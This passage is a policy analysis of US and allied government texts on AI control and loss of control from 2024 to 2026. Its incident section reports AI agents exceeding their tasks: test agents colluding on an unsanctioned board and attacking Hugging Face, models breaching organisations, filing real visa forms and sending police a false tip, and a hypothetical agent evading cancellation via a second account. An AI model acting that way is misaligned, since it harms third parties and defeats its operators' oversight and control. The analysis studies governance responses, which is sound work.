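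The next joint test covered OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes tests in cyber attacks, biology, and software and AI development. Experts from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber tests, the kind of cooperation Biden had asked for. The American testers found that o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier model.

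The third area relates to Biden's order about models that build other models. AISI set o1 up as an agent and asked it to improve existing machine learning models. On a scale from no improvement (0 per cent) to the most that people had achieved (100 per cent), o1 averaged 48 per cent and the best comparison model averaged 49. So o1 could do some of the work of an AI engineer, but no more than its predecessors.

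The published findings don't address whether o1 would act maliciously on its own or try to escape oversight. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) lists the same three areas. The testers also warned that their version of o1 had trouble using software tools, so a better adapted version might have scored higher, and underestimating a model is more dangerous in a safety test than overestimating it.

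The U.S. AI Safety Institute released a second public draft of its guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in January 2025. The draft cites the order in NSM-25 and repeats the 2023 definition of such models, including the clause on evading human control. Its advice covers only deliberate misuse, and a note excludes accidental harms to public safety. The appendices apply the advice to chemical and biological weapons and to cyber attacks, the subjects NSM-25 puts first.

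The staff acknowledged that developers should also manage other risks and referred them to existing NIST guidance. The staff's seven objectives range from identifying potential misuse to disclosing how a company manages it, and a developer could meet all seven without checking whether its model deceives the people who run it.

Biden had also ordered AISI to send the president an annual summary of its safety assessments, with the first due by 21 July 2025. The order stayed in force under Trump until NSPM-11 replaced the memorandum in June 2026, but officials did not have to publish the summary.

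## What do US security documents of 2025 and 2026 say?

Biden's AI memorandum, NSM-25, stayed in force for more than sixteen months of Trump's second term, but Trump's officials began publishing their own AI plans long before he replaced it. Those plans put speed first, though some also cover the control of AI systems, in a few places more precisely than NSM-25 did. The fiercest argument about control in this period was between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers.

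### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. According to its opening lines, the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Most of its recommendations are about removing regulations, building data centres and power supplies, and selling American AI abroad.

*National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the phrase "AI safety" does not appear in the plan. Earlier that year, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The administration then renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

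A word search would therefore miss the most relevant section of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025, AGORA database copy), "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". The plan acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. This makes a system hard to predict, and so hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a programme on interpretability, "AI control systems" and resistance to attack.

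AI safety researchers use "AI control" for methods that stop a system from doing harm even if it is trying to, for example by having a second model check its actions. A DARPA manager could fund such methods under this heading. The plan doesn't define the term, so the manager could also fund better passwords and user permissions. The officials said the purpose was to use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in national security, which resembles Sullivan's 2024 argument that confidence speeds adoption.

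The 2025 AI Action Plan's section on testing frontier models is narrower than NSM-25 because it omits "system autonomy", which Biden's memorandum had assigned to CAISI's predecessor. Under the plan, CAISI was to work with developers and other agencies on cyber attacks, on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and on new security vulnerabilities. It was to look for "backdoors and other malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems, where a foreign developer would have planted them. The plan also gives a competitive reason for testing American models, which is that their risks are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have.

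The plan also covers emergencies. Officials wanted the government's cyber incident playbooks to include AI, and response teams to have suitable standards and portable kits, to minimize harm to critical services "if systems fail". They seem to have had breakdowns in mind, but the preparation would also help with a runaway AI agent, because an electricity company with one on its network would probably call one of these teams.

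One recommendation for the Pentagon could add to passive loss of control. Once the department has successfully automated a workflow with AI, it should "strive to permanently transition" to the automated version as quickly as practicable. This is sensible for travel claims, but the recommendation also covers the department's major operational functions, and officials did not suggest checking whether staff could still do the work if the AI failed.

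The AI Action Plan pleasantly surprised safety advocates. In Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called it "cautiously promising". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60* found "a surprisingly strong focus on AI safety" along with items of concern. Low expectations probably explain part of this reaction. Every measure on control in the plan is a "recommended policy action" with no deadline or budget.

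The National Security Strategy of December 2025 adds little on AI risk. Its brief passages on AI mainly call for American technology and standards to lead the world in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing.

### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

Hegseth issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation on 9 January 2026 and gave a speech about them three days later, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. The Department of War's AI strategy (2026) commits it to becoming an "AI-first" force. Hegseth set up seven "pace-setting projects". One gives commercial models to the department's three million staff. Another develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps that end in a strike.

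Much of the criticism has focused on a sentence in which Hegseth wrote that the department had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment.

AI researchers would take the phrase to mean misalignment. If Hegseth meant that, he was telling officers to field systems that might pursue the wrong goals, because waiting would be worse. But managers also use "alignment" for agreement between offices, and Hegseth wrote elsewhere in the memorandum of acting "aligned with" the Action Plan and of guidance that "aligns with" his orders. If he meant that kind of alignment, he was telling officers not to wait until everyone had agreed.

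The surrounding sentences are about adoption rates and cycle times, which fits the managerial meaning of "alignment" as agreement among offices. But most specialists would expect the technical meaning in a memorandum about AI models. The practical difference is small, because the offices whose agreement an officer might skip include the testers who could discover that a system was misaligned.

Hegseth's claim is plausible for a tool that summarises documents, where mistakes do little harm and staff can correct them. It is much less plausible for agents that take part in a strike. He applied it to both, and he did not say how imperfect the alignment could be.

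Hegseth's orders require the department to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and make this a "primary procurement criterion". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not in statute. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers". In a speech, as reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treated barriers such as "test and evaluation" as operational risks.

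Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* complained that the department would measure success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability or performance. That is a little unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", which should expose a system that performs badly. Those measures would be less likely to reveal that an otherwise effective system was also doing something nobody asked for.

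### What Congress asked for

Congress was more cautious. The defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Its main subject is AI more advanced than any existing system, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence".

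In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, Congress requires the committee to forecast the technology, study adversaries' pursuit of AGI and write a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI. The strategy must assess "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence" through technical or other controls. The named officials on the committee must report by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report.

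The wording around this duty is weaker. The committee is to describe guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making" only "to the extent practical", and the clause names misuse as the other danger. Congress did not define AGI. The duty on overriding AI is part of an assessment of how AI affects commanders, so the committee could fulfill it by describing the approvals a commander gives, without asking whether a system might resist being overridden.

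In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) thought the committee could prompt planning that officials might otherwise neglect. But they noted that it has no dedicated staff or budget and might meet only three or four times before the report is due. Its senior members might delegate the work to subordinates who simply draft a report that satisfies Congress. By 30 June 2026, there was no public sign that the committee existed, although the law did not require an announcement. Senator Jim Banks had asked the Pentagon for a briefing in March and suggested that it focus on competition with China.

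Another section of the act requires a standard framework, due in June 2027, for assessing the department's AI models. The department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Under Hegseth's 30-day target, a model that a company released in June 2026 could have reached troops in July, about eighteen months before the January 2028 deadline. The department's ordinary security approvals would still apply, unless somebody waived them.

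The framework's definition of a major system also leaves out systems with fewer than 500 users a year and those still in research. Basumallik and colleagues warned that the excluded systems could include some of the most powerful ones, in the settings hardest to monitor. An experimental cyber agent with a dozen operators would be an example.

A third section requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09, its rule on autonomous weapons, and to explain why. These notices would let members see whether Hegseth's wartime approach was being applied to such weapons.

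The defence act for fiscal 2027 could add more, but Congress had not passed it by 17 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected it to be settled together with the defence spending bill. The drafts that committees approved in the summer would rewrite the rules on autonomous weapons. The House version would require the Pentagon to have procedures to identify who is responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" a use of force. The two chambers' proposals also included using AI agents at scale and speed, and reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department, which could cover an agent that never fires a weapon.

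### The four words in NSPM-11

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. He blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for relying too much on single suppliers, and he ordered agencies to adopt AI faster. The public text describes threats from several parties, including competitors, adversaries and, in one clause, commercial companies. It does not describe an AI system doing anything harmful on its own.

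But he also ordered national security agencies to ensure that all the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House text defines each quality as an ability:

- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended conditions.
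- Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it works towards chosen objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to watch how a system runs and what results it produces, and to "take corrective action as needed".

Reliability and robustness describe a tool that works. Steerability is close to what researchers mean by alignment, because it concerns the objectives a system pursues. Controllability concerns what people can do when the system still goes wrong. NSM-25 had no such definitions, and its accompanying detailed safeguards applied mainly to high-impact uses, whereas Trump's standard applies to everything these agencies adopt.

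The requirement's weakness is that Trump did not specify how quickly a correction must work, or whether it must work against a system that hides what it is doing. In the invented case of the supply-network agent, a technician monitored the agent and cancelled its account, but the agent carried on with a second account. An agency could argue that it had monitored the system and taken corrective action. A stricter official would reply that an agency can correct a system only if its corrections work.

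The requirement that AI systems "respect the chain of command" could be aimed at AI agents that give themselves permissions no officer granted, since the definitions describe the chain as a "succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control. It could also be aimed at companies that use their terms of service to overrule a commander, which is the likelier concern given the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

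Another definition relevant to emergencies is that of "AI incident response", which means preparing for, detecting and recovering from degraded performance or "data loss or spillage" (spillage is secret information reaching a system not cleared for it). The definition covers intentional and unintentional causes, including malfunctions and attacks by adversaries.

The definition fits the supply-network agent badly. The agent was installing the updates, so its performance had not degraded, and no data had gone missing. An official could call its behaviour a malfunction, but the definition treats malfunctions as examples of degradation or data loss. If the agent had copied classified files to an ordinary server, the definition would cover the incident because of the files. It therefore mostly excludes systems that exceed their authority while working well.

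NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response," but none of its public orders uses the term or requires anyone to prepare such a response. The drafters may have removed an order and left the definition behind, or the classified annex may use the term.

Some orders could still help. Agencies must prioritise research on steerability and controllability, but they have no deadline. The Pentagon, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence must produce standard testing methods. They and other departments must also write a joint strategy for managing AI risk, but its stated purpose is to protect the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of critical AI systems. These terms come from computer security, which is concerned with protecting a system from someone else.

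When Trump rescinded NSM-25, he also ended its requirement that a civilian institute test commercial models for autonomous malicious behaviour. NSPM-11 has no equivalent requirement. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) notes that a separate executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary regime for cutting-edge models.

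### Anthropic and the off switch

The policy on controllable AI also uses "control" in a different sense. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no commercial entity or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American personnel depend on for their missions, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval.

The background is a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In his January strategy, Hegseth had ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. According to Nguyen, the company refused to drop these limits, and the Pentagon, which wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk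 and turned to other suppliers. The dispute became public in February 2026 and led to a legal battle. In May, the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a fact sheet on NSPM-11.

Nguyen thought the dispute was about who controls a deployed system and what the government may lawfully do with it. The clause on disabling systems gives that control to the government. Who decides what is lawful remains open, and the company, the executive, the courts and Congress could all claim a say.

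Anthropic's limit on weapons concerned human control over the use of force, while the Pentagon was concerned about its power over a supplier. Neither position, as Nguyen described it, was about a model escaping its operators, but the clause affects that danger because it determines who can switch a model off.

The case for the clause is strong in wartime. If a commander's planning software stopped working during an operation, because of a contract dispute or because an enemy had broken into the supplier's network, people could die. The clause does not stop the government from turning the system off itself.

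The case against the clause is that the developer may be the first to learn that a model is dangerous. Suppose its researchers discovered that a model already in military use behaved well only when it detected monitoring. Under the clause, the company should not be able to withdraw the model on its own and would need approval for a material repair. That is tolerable if officials act quickly, but they would be deciding about a technology that, in Nguyen's words, the United States "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

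The clause is also hard to apply literally. In NSPM-11, the words about government approval might apply only to modifying a system, in which case companies would be barred from keeping an off switch even with permission. The White House fact sheet applies the approval requirement to disabling and degrading a system too, and Nguyen read the clause that way. A company that runs a model on its own servers can always switch it off, whatever it promises. To remove that capability, the government would have to run the model on machines it controls.

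Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the termination requirement as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. But because controllable AI is one of the policies, an agency could in principle also end the contract of a company that kept delivering AI agents nobody could correct.

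### How experts read the memorandum

Horowitz, who had overseen the 2023 weapons directive, found "more continuity than change" in NSPM-11 aside from the rhetoric. He pointed to the chain of human accountability from the public through the president to the soldier, an idea with support in both parties. He questioned whether people would trust this White House to carry out a policy that depends on respect for institutional limits, and how the country would benefit from giving up one of the leading AI companies.

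Nguyen called the approach "assured intelligence". In his account, the government cannot build frontier models, so it builds what it needs to trust models made by others, including its own tests, a test range and expert staff. He thought Congress should write these mechanisms into law and fund them. He also described the standard for AI systems as "precise", which is an overstatement. Its terms are defined, but until officials publish a test, two agencies could apply them quite differently.

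The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, took the opposite view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). It objected that Trump had provided nothing to replace the framework that accompanied NSM-25. It also criticised a reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too.

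Other reactions also differed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco wrote that Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the updated policies and the hiring of technical staff.

These readers mostly looked at different parts of the text. Small Wars Journal exaggerated the contrast, because NSM-25 was also mostly about staying ahead of China. Horowitz was right about accountability, where the two presidents' language is similar. EPIC was right about the framework. Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" at once but gave officials 90 days to write a new policy on governing AI in national security systems. In the meantime, agencies had Trump's four qualities and their own existing rules, but not the framework's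 list of forbidden uses.

Trump's memorandum sets a broader standard on loss of control than NSM-25 did, but NSM-25 gave a more specific order, which is easier to check. It directed an office to test whether models could act maliciously on their own. Neither memorandum requires anyone to test whether an AI system can get around an attempt to shut it down.

### The orders due in September and October

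Eleven orders in NSPM-11 have deadlines. Four were due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and seven within 120 days, by 3 October.

| Due | Order | What NSPM-11 says about publication |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Nothing |
| 3 September | Issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems | Nothing |
| 3 September | Issue an annex on sensitive matters | Classified |
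| 3 September | Write a plan for computing facilities, which should include an AI test range | Nothing |
| 3 October | Write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | Senior officials review it "prior to publication" |
| 3 October | Submit standard methods for testing AI | White House officials review them before publication, "where appropriate" |
| 3 October | Speed up buying, form security partnerships with companies, share data and models, start a reserve of outside experts, and create a training curriculum | Nothing |

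It is unclear from public information whether officials have carried out any of these orders. They did not appear to have published a revised weapons directive by early October. Members of Congress may know more, because an earlier defence act requires the Pentagon to brief its oversight committees within 30 days of changing that directive.

The Pentagon's September instruction on AI-assisted software also requires developers to record the models and versions they used to write or test code. The instruction may be unrelated to these orders; MeriTalk's report did not connect it to NSPM-11.

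The testing methods matter most for loss of control, because they could determine how "controllable" is measured. Officials could require testers to give an agent a reason to keep working and then try to stop it, or they could check only that it has an off switch. Trump's order allows them to set the methods "at appropriate classification levels", so they could meet the deadline without telling the public which methods they chose.

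## Did the AI incidents of 2026 change how the US government writes about control?

The incidents led to one change in how the US government writes about control. In October 2026, three federal agencies published guidance with a definition that covers an AI system acting against its operators' controls without being told to. Neither NSM-25 nor NSPM-11 had such a definition. But the guidance is voluntary, and other officials responded to the same events by writing about criminals, product liability and American leadership.

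### What the agents did

The largest case was a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked it between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In August, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

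Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In October it disclosed a smaller case, which Hoefer describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). A model under test was meant to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way between May and August, none of which the department processed.

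Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained about the delay.

OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it identified them, and the visa applications were unsuccessful, so these cases do not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control. But they are examples of steps that could lead to it. In each case a system exceeded its task, and in at least two the developer found out late.

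### The accord and the new name

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls to monitor what their models can do, and how well aligned they are, during training and deployment.
2. An internal team to make sure the controls work.
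3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that managers fix problems.

One clause in the accord's first layer plainly responds to the summer's events. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quotes the companies' promise that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This covers a model that hacks without being told to. The rest of the accord reads more like a promise about product quality. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the signatories said the checks would give people confidence that the technology is "operating as intended".

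The accord is not legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method, so each company can choose an evaluator and a standard that suit it. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

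Trump described the accord as "morally binding" and presented AI mainly as a contest. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said at the event, adding that there would probably be no second place. By then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly named "loss of control" as a danger and called for companies to pace their development of new models. Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising such worries.

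On the same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in its communications and policy documents. In the order, which Hindustan Times reprints in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, he wrote that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" and did not give risk as a reason for the change.

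The government is still writing about the same systems, because the order gives "super intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in existing law. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the clause. The legal definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives", which would include a program that sorts post by reading addresses. Officials who want to write about superintelligence in the researchers' sense now need a different term.

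Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition for Congress to enact. The proposal must consider whether to broaden the current definition. A broader one could cover systems that pursue objectives nobody set, which the current wording does not mention.

### A name for what went wrong

The most important text on loss of control is NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and published on 16 October. It introduces the term "SI control incident" for cases in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has placed on a task or the measures that ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The definition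 does not require harm to anyone outside the developer.

In a footnote, the drafters distinguished a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. An agent could cause both by breaking into another company's network, or only a control incident by, for example, making an unauthorised payment.

The distinction excludes misuse. The drafters count an agent's actions as instructed if it obeys instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, or if somebody deliberately sabotaged the model. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the test is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. This will sometimes be hard to decide. OpenAI's testers, for example, had told their agents to hack, but had not told them to hack Hugging Face. The drafters partly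 addressed this by including limits that an operator has left "implicit", so a company could not escape the definition by saying it had never forbidden the agent to attack a real business.

NSPM-11's definition of AI incident response barely covered the behaviour of the invented supply-network agent, which kept working after a technician cancelled its account. The October definition almost certainly would cover it.

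The new term is much broader than loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' sense, because it does not depend on how hard recovery is. An agent that an engineer stops within a minute can still cause a control incident, which makes the category good for early warnings. The drafters added a second category for near-misses, events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. They left a common severity scale for future work, so for now "control incident" covers both a stray visa form and a mass break-in.

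The guidance covers preparing for control incidents, detecting and stopping them, recovering from them, and reporting them. It advises developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often, to build ways of shutting agents down quickly, and to test control measures before using them. A developer that followed this advice seriously would come close to the shutdown test missing from the Pentagon's weapons directive and both presidential memoranda. But the guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and although it may also apply to those that deploy them, it does not order the Pentagon or any other agency to do anything.

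The summer's incidents do not account for all of this. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the guidance carries out a recommendation in the July 2025 AI Action Plan and builds on a workshop held in May 2026. Raunak and Cihon's NIST slides for that workshop, *AI Incident Management* (2026), quoted the Action Plan's concern with limiting the damage "if systems fail". Five months later, the agencies were writing about systems that act without instruction and undermine oversight. The incidents probably explain part of that shift, since the guidance is specifically about training and evaluation, where OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had gone wrong.

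### Responsibility and the race

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. He wrote that its job is to coordinate federal work "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management.

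The Super Intelligence Force adopted a charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, wrote that the meeting started the 120 days the force has to settle how the government should handle the technology. That would make the deadline 12 February 2027, or 1 February if the 120 days are counted from Trump's announcement.

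The Force also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. Its three subjects are cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last is the closest the Force has come to treating control as a separate problem. The phrase could mean keeping control of models or deciding which company is responsible for them. The officials' public remarks mostly suggest the second meaning.

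In a television interview on 17 October, Clayton said of companies whose AI hacks a website, "If your product does that, you are responsible". He also rejected the idea that a system's autonomy excuses the company from blame. According to MeriTalk, he used the visa case to explain why the Force was considering mandatory incident reporting.

This treats a runaway agent as a defective product. Nobody has to prove what a model was trying to do, and a company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to prevent it. But the approach works less well as the danger grows, because compensation comes after the harm. In the worst cases of loss of control, the damage might be irreversible or far more than any company could pay for.

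Kupor made a similar argument about responsibility on 12 October, telling CNBC that companies releasing products they believe they cannot control should take existing law seriously. Asked about a general slowdown, he replied, "There is no magical kill switch somewhere", and said adversaries would keep advancing whatever the United States did. He said the goal was "to make sure that we continue to win" and to do so responsibly, MeriTalk reported.

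AI safety researchers normally use "kill switch" to mean a way of turning off a dangerous system. Kupor meant a way of stopping a whole industry in every country at once. His argument is a reasonable reply to people who want America to pause alone, but it isn't relevant to whether a company can stop its own agents, which was the question the summer's incidents raised. A government could require companies to prove they can, and it wouldn't have to ask anyone to slow down much.

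### Prosecutors and diplomats

The Justice Department wrote about misuse throughout. It set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum dated 13 October and made public on 5 November. Its aim, as quoted in National Law Review (2026), is to protect American leadership against "compromise" and prevent misuse by foreign states, transnational criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. Attorney General Todd Blanche spoke of technologies that must not be "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

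Prosecutors naturally focus on bad actors because they need someone to prosecute, but their work could also affect how developers control AI. The task force will write guidance on judging companies' compliance measures, which prosecutors could use to ask whether a developer took reasonable care to contain its agents. The task force will also advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The memorandum came three days before the agencies' definition of a control incident.

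Diplomats left the question of control more open. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The two governments planned another exchange by November.

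"Incident" could mean a cyber attack by one side, a malfunctioning weapon or an AI agent that has escaped from a laboratory. The channel would be most useful for an escaped agent, because the first government to notice might not be the one whose company built it. Both governments would need to agree in advance that an escape counts as an incident. If they did, they would be cooperating on a danger that neither can blame on the other's intentions.

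### Reporting without a rule

Hoefer makes the best case that something real has changed. A collection of reports on incidents and near-misses would show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them, and give evaluators actual behaviour to test for. The Force has put Michael in charge of designing a channel for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Kupor wants the government to be able to check companies' safety claims independently. At the start of 2026, the federal government had no system of this kind for loss of control.

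The case against a change is mostly about whether the federal measures have legal force. When Trump named the officials, Senator Mark Warner complained that nobody knew what authority Clayton's role would have or whether he would review the most advanced models. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) contrasts the accord with recent state laws that require companies to report critical incidents. A state can therefore legally require a company to report, while the federal government relies on warnings from the Force that late reports "will not be tolerated".

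The officials' two aims also interfere with each other. Hoefer notes that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it would help other developers. The more firmly Clayton insists on responsibility, the more carefully companies' lawyers will edit what engineers write. Prompt reporting also depends on detection. Anthropic could not have told the Philadelphia police about the false tip in August, because it did not yet know that its model had sent it.

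MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes how NIST continued the work in November with a plan to revise its main guide to incident response. Participants in the May workshop had warned that agent failures may happen faster than people can respond. The revised guide would have one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and NIST said it might add a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

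## What do the strategies of US allies say?

British officials named misaligned AI as a danger in a civilian national strategy in 2021, five years before American agencies defined an "SI control incident". The Ministry of Defence, however, has planned for AI much as the Pentagon has, as a technology to adopt before adversaries do. NATO, the European Union and the other allies discussed here show a similar split between civilian and defence institutions, though some institutions don't fit the pattern.

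### A long-term risk, taken "seriously"

The UK government published its *National AI Strategy* in September 2021, six months after the US commission's final report. The Office for AI, a small civilian policy unit, wrote it to help make Britain "an AI and science superpower". In a short passage on risk, the strategy says the government takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes it would bring.

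The danger in that sentence is the system itself, with no adversary involved, whereas the US commissioners had given no warning about general AI that March. But the British officials did not explain how such a system would do harm, or whether anyone could stop it. They moved on to dangers "here and now", such as deepfakes, disinformation from authoritarian regimes and attacks on infrastructure, and then promised to protect the country from both "bad actors using AI" and "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself".

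Two of the ten actions in the chapter on governance follow from this. The Office for AI was to coordinate work across government to assess long-term AI safety, including whether officials had enough technical expertise. The government was also to work with defence and security agencies and leading researchers on how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". Only the first action has a named office, and neither has a deadline, whereas officials promised a white paper on AI regulation by early 2022.

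### "AI is not itself a threat"

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) followed nine months later. The ministry wanted to be the most effective, efficient, trusted and influential defence organisation in the world "for our size", and one of its four objectives was to "adopt and exploit AI at pace and scale". In the foreword, Defence Secretary Ben Wallace complained that people too often spoke of AI as a potential threat, though he agreed that AI systems did pose one "in the hands of our adversaries". The chapter on international policy states flatly that "AI is not itself a threat".

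Read alone, that line would rule out loss of control, but it comes from a passage on deterrence in which the ministry argued that AI could also reduce the threats Britain faces. Elsewhere in the chapter, the ministry promised to consider "extreme and even existential risks which may arise". The start of that promise seems to come from the civilian strategy, because both texts mention maintaining "a broad perspective on implications and threats", but the ministry added the words about existential risk.

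The strategy does not specify which existential risks it means. The examples that follow are disinformation, deepfakes that paralyse national decision-making, and bottlenecks in the supply of computer chips. The ministry was to help other departments with wargames and scenario studies. It set itself no deadline for this work, whereas every command and function in the ministry had six months to respond formally to the strategy as a whole.

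A passage on military confidence-building discusses AI risk more directly. It predicts that AI-enabled forces will "display unexpected behaviours" because of interactions between systems, cyber attacks or deliberate choice. Some systems will malfunction, especially if armed forces compromise on safety to field them quickly. With less human involvement in operations, "or even control over" them, fighting could escalate. The US commissioners had almost the same worry about autonomous weapons. The passage's remedies are also similar to theirs, and include codes of conduct, shared testing methods and talks with potential adversaries.

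The ministry also wanted to learn from industries such as finance, which have devised ways to limit shocks in fast, competitive markets. Stock exchanges, for instance, halt trading automatically when prices fall too quickly. A military version would be a rule that stops machines on both sides for a few minutes, like the "tripwires" in the US commission's report, but the ministry did not ask anyone to design one.

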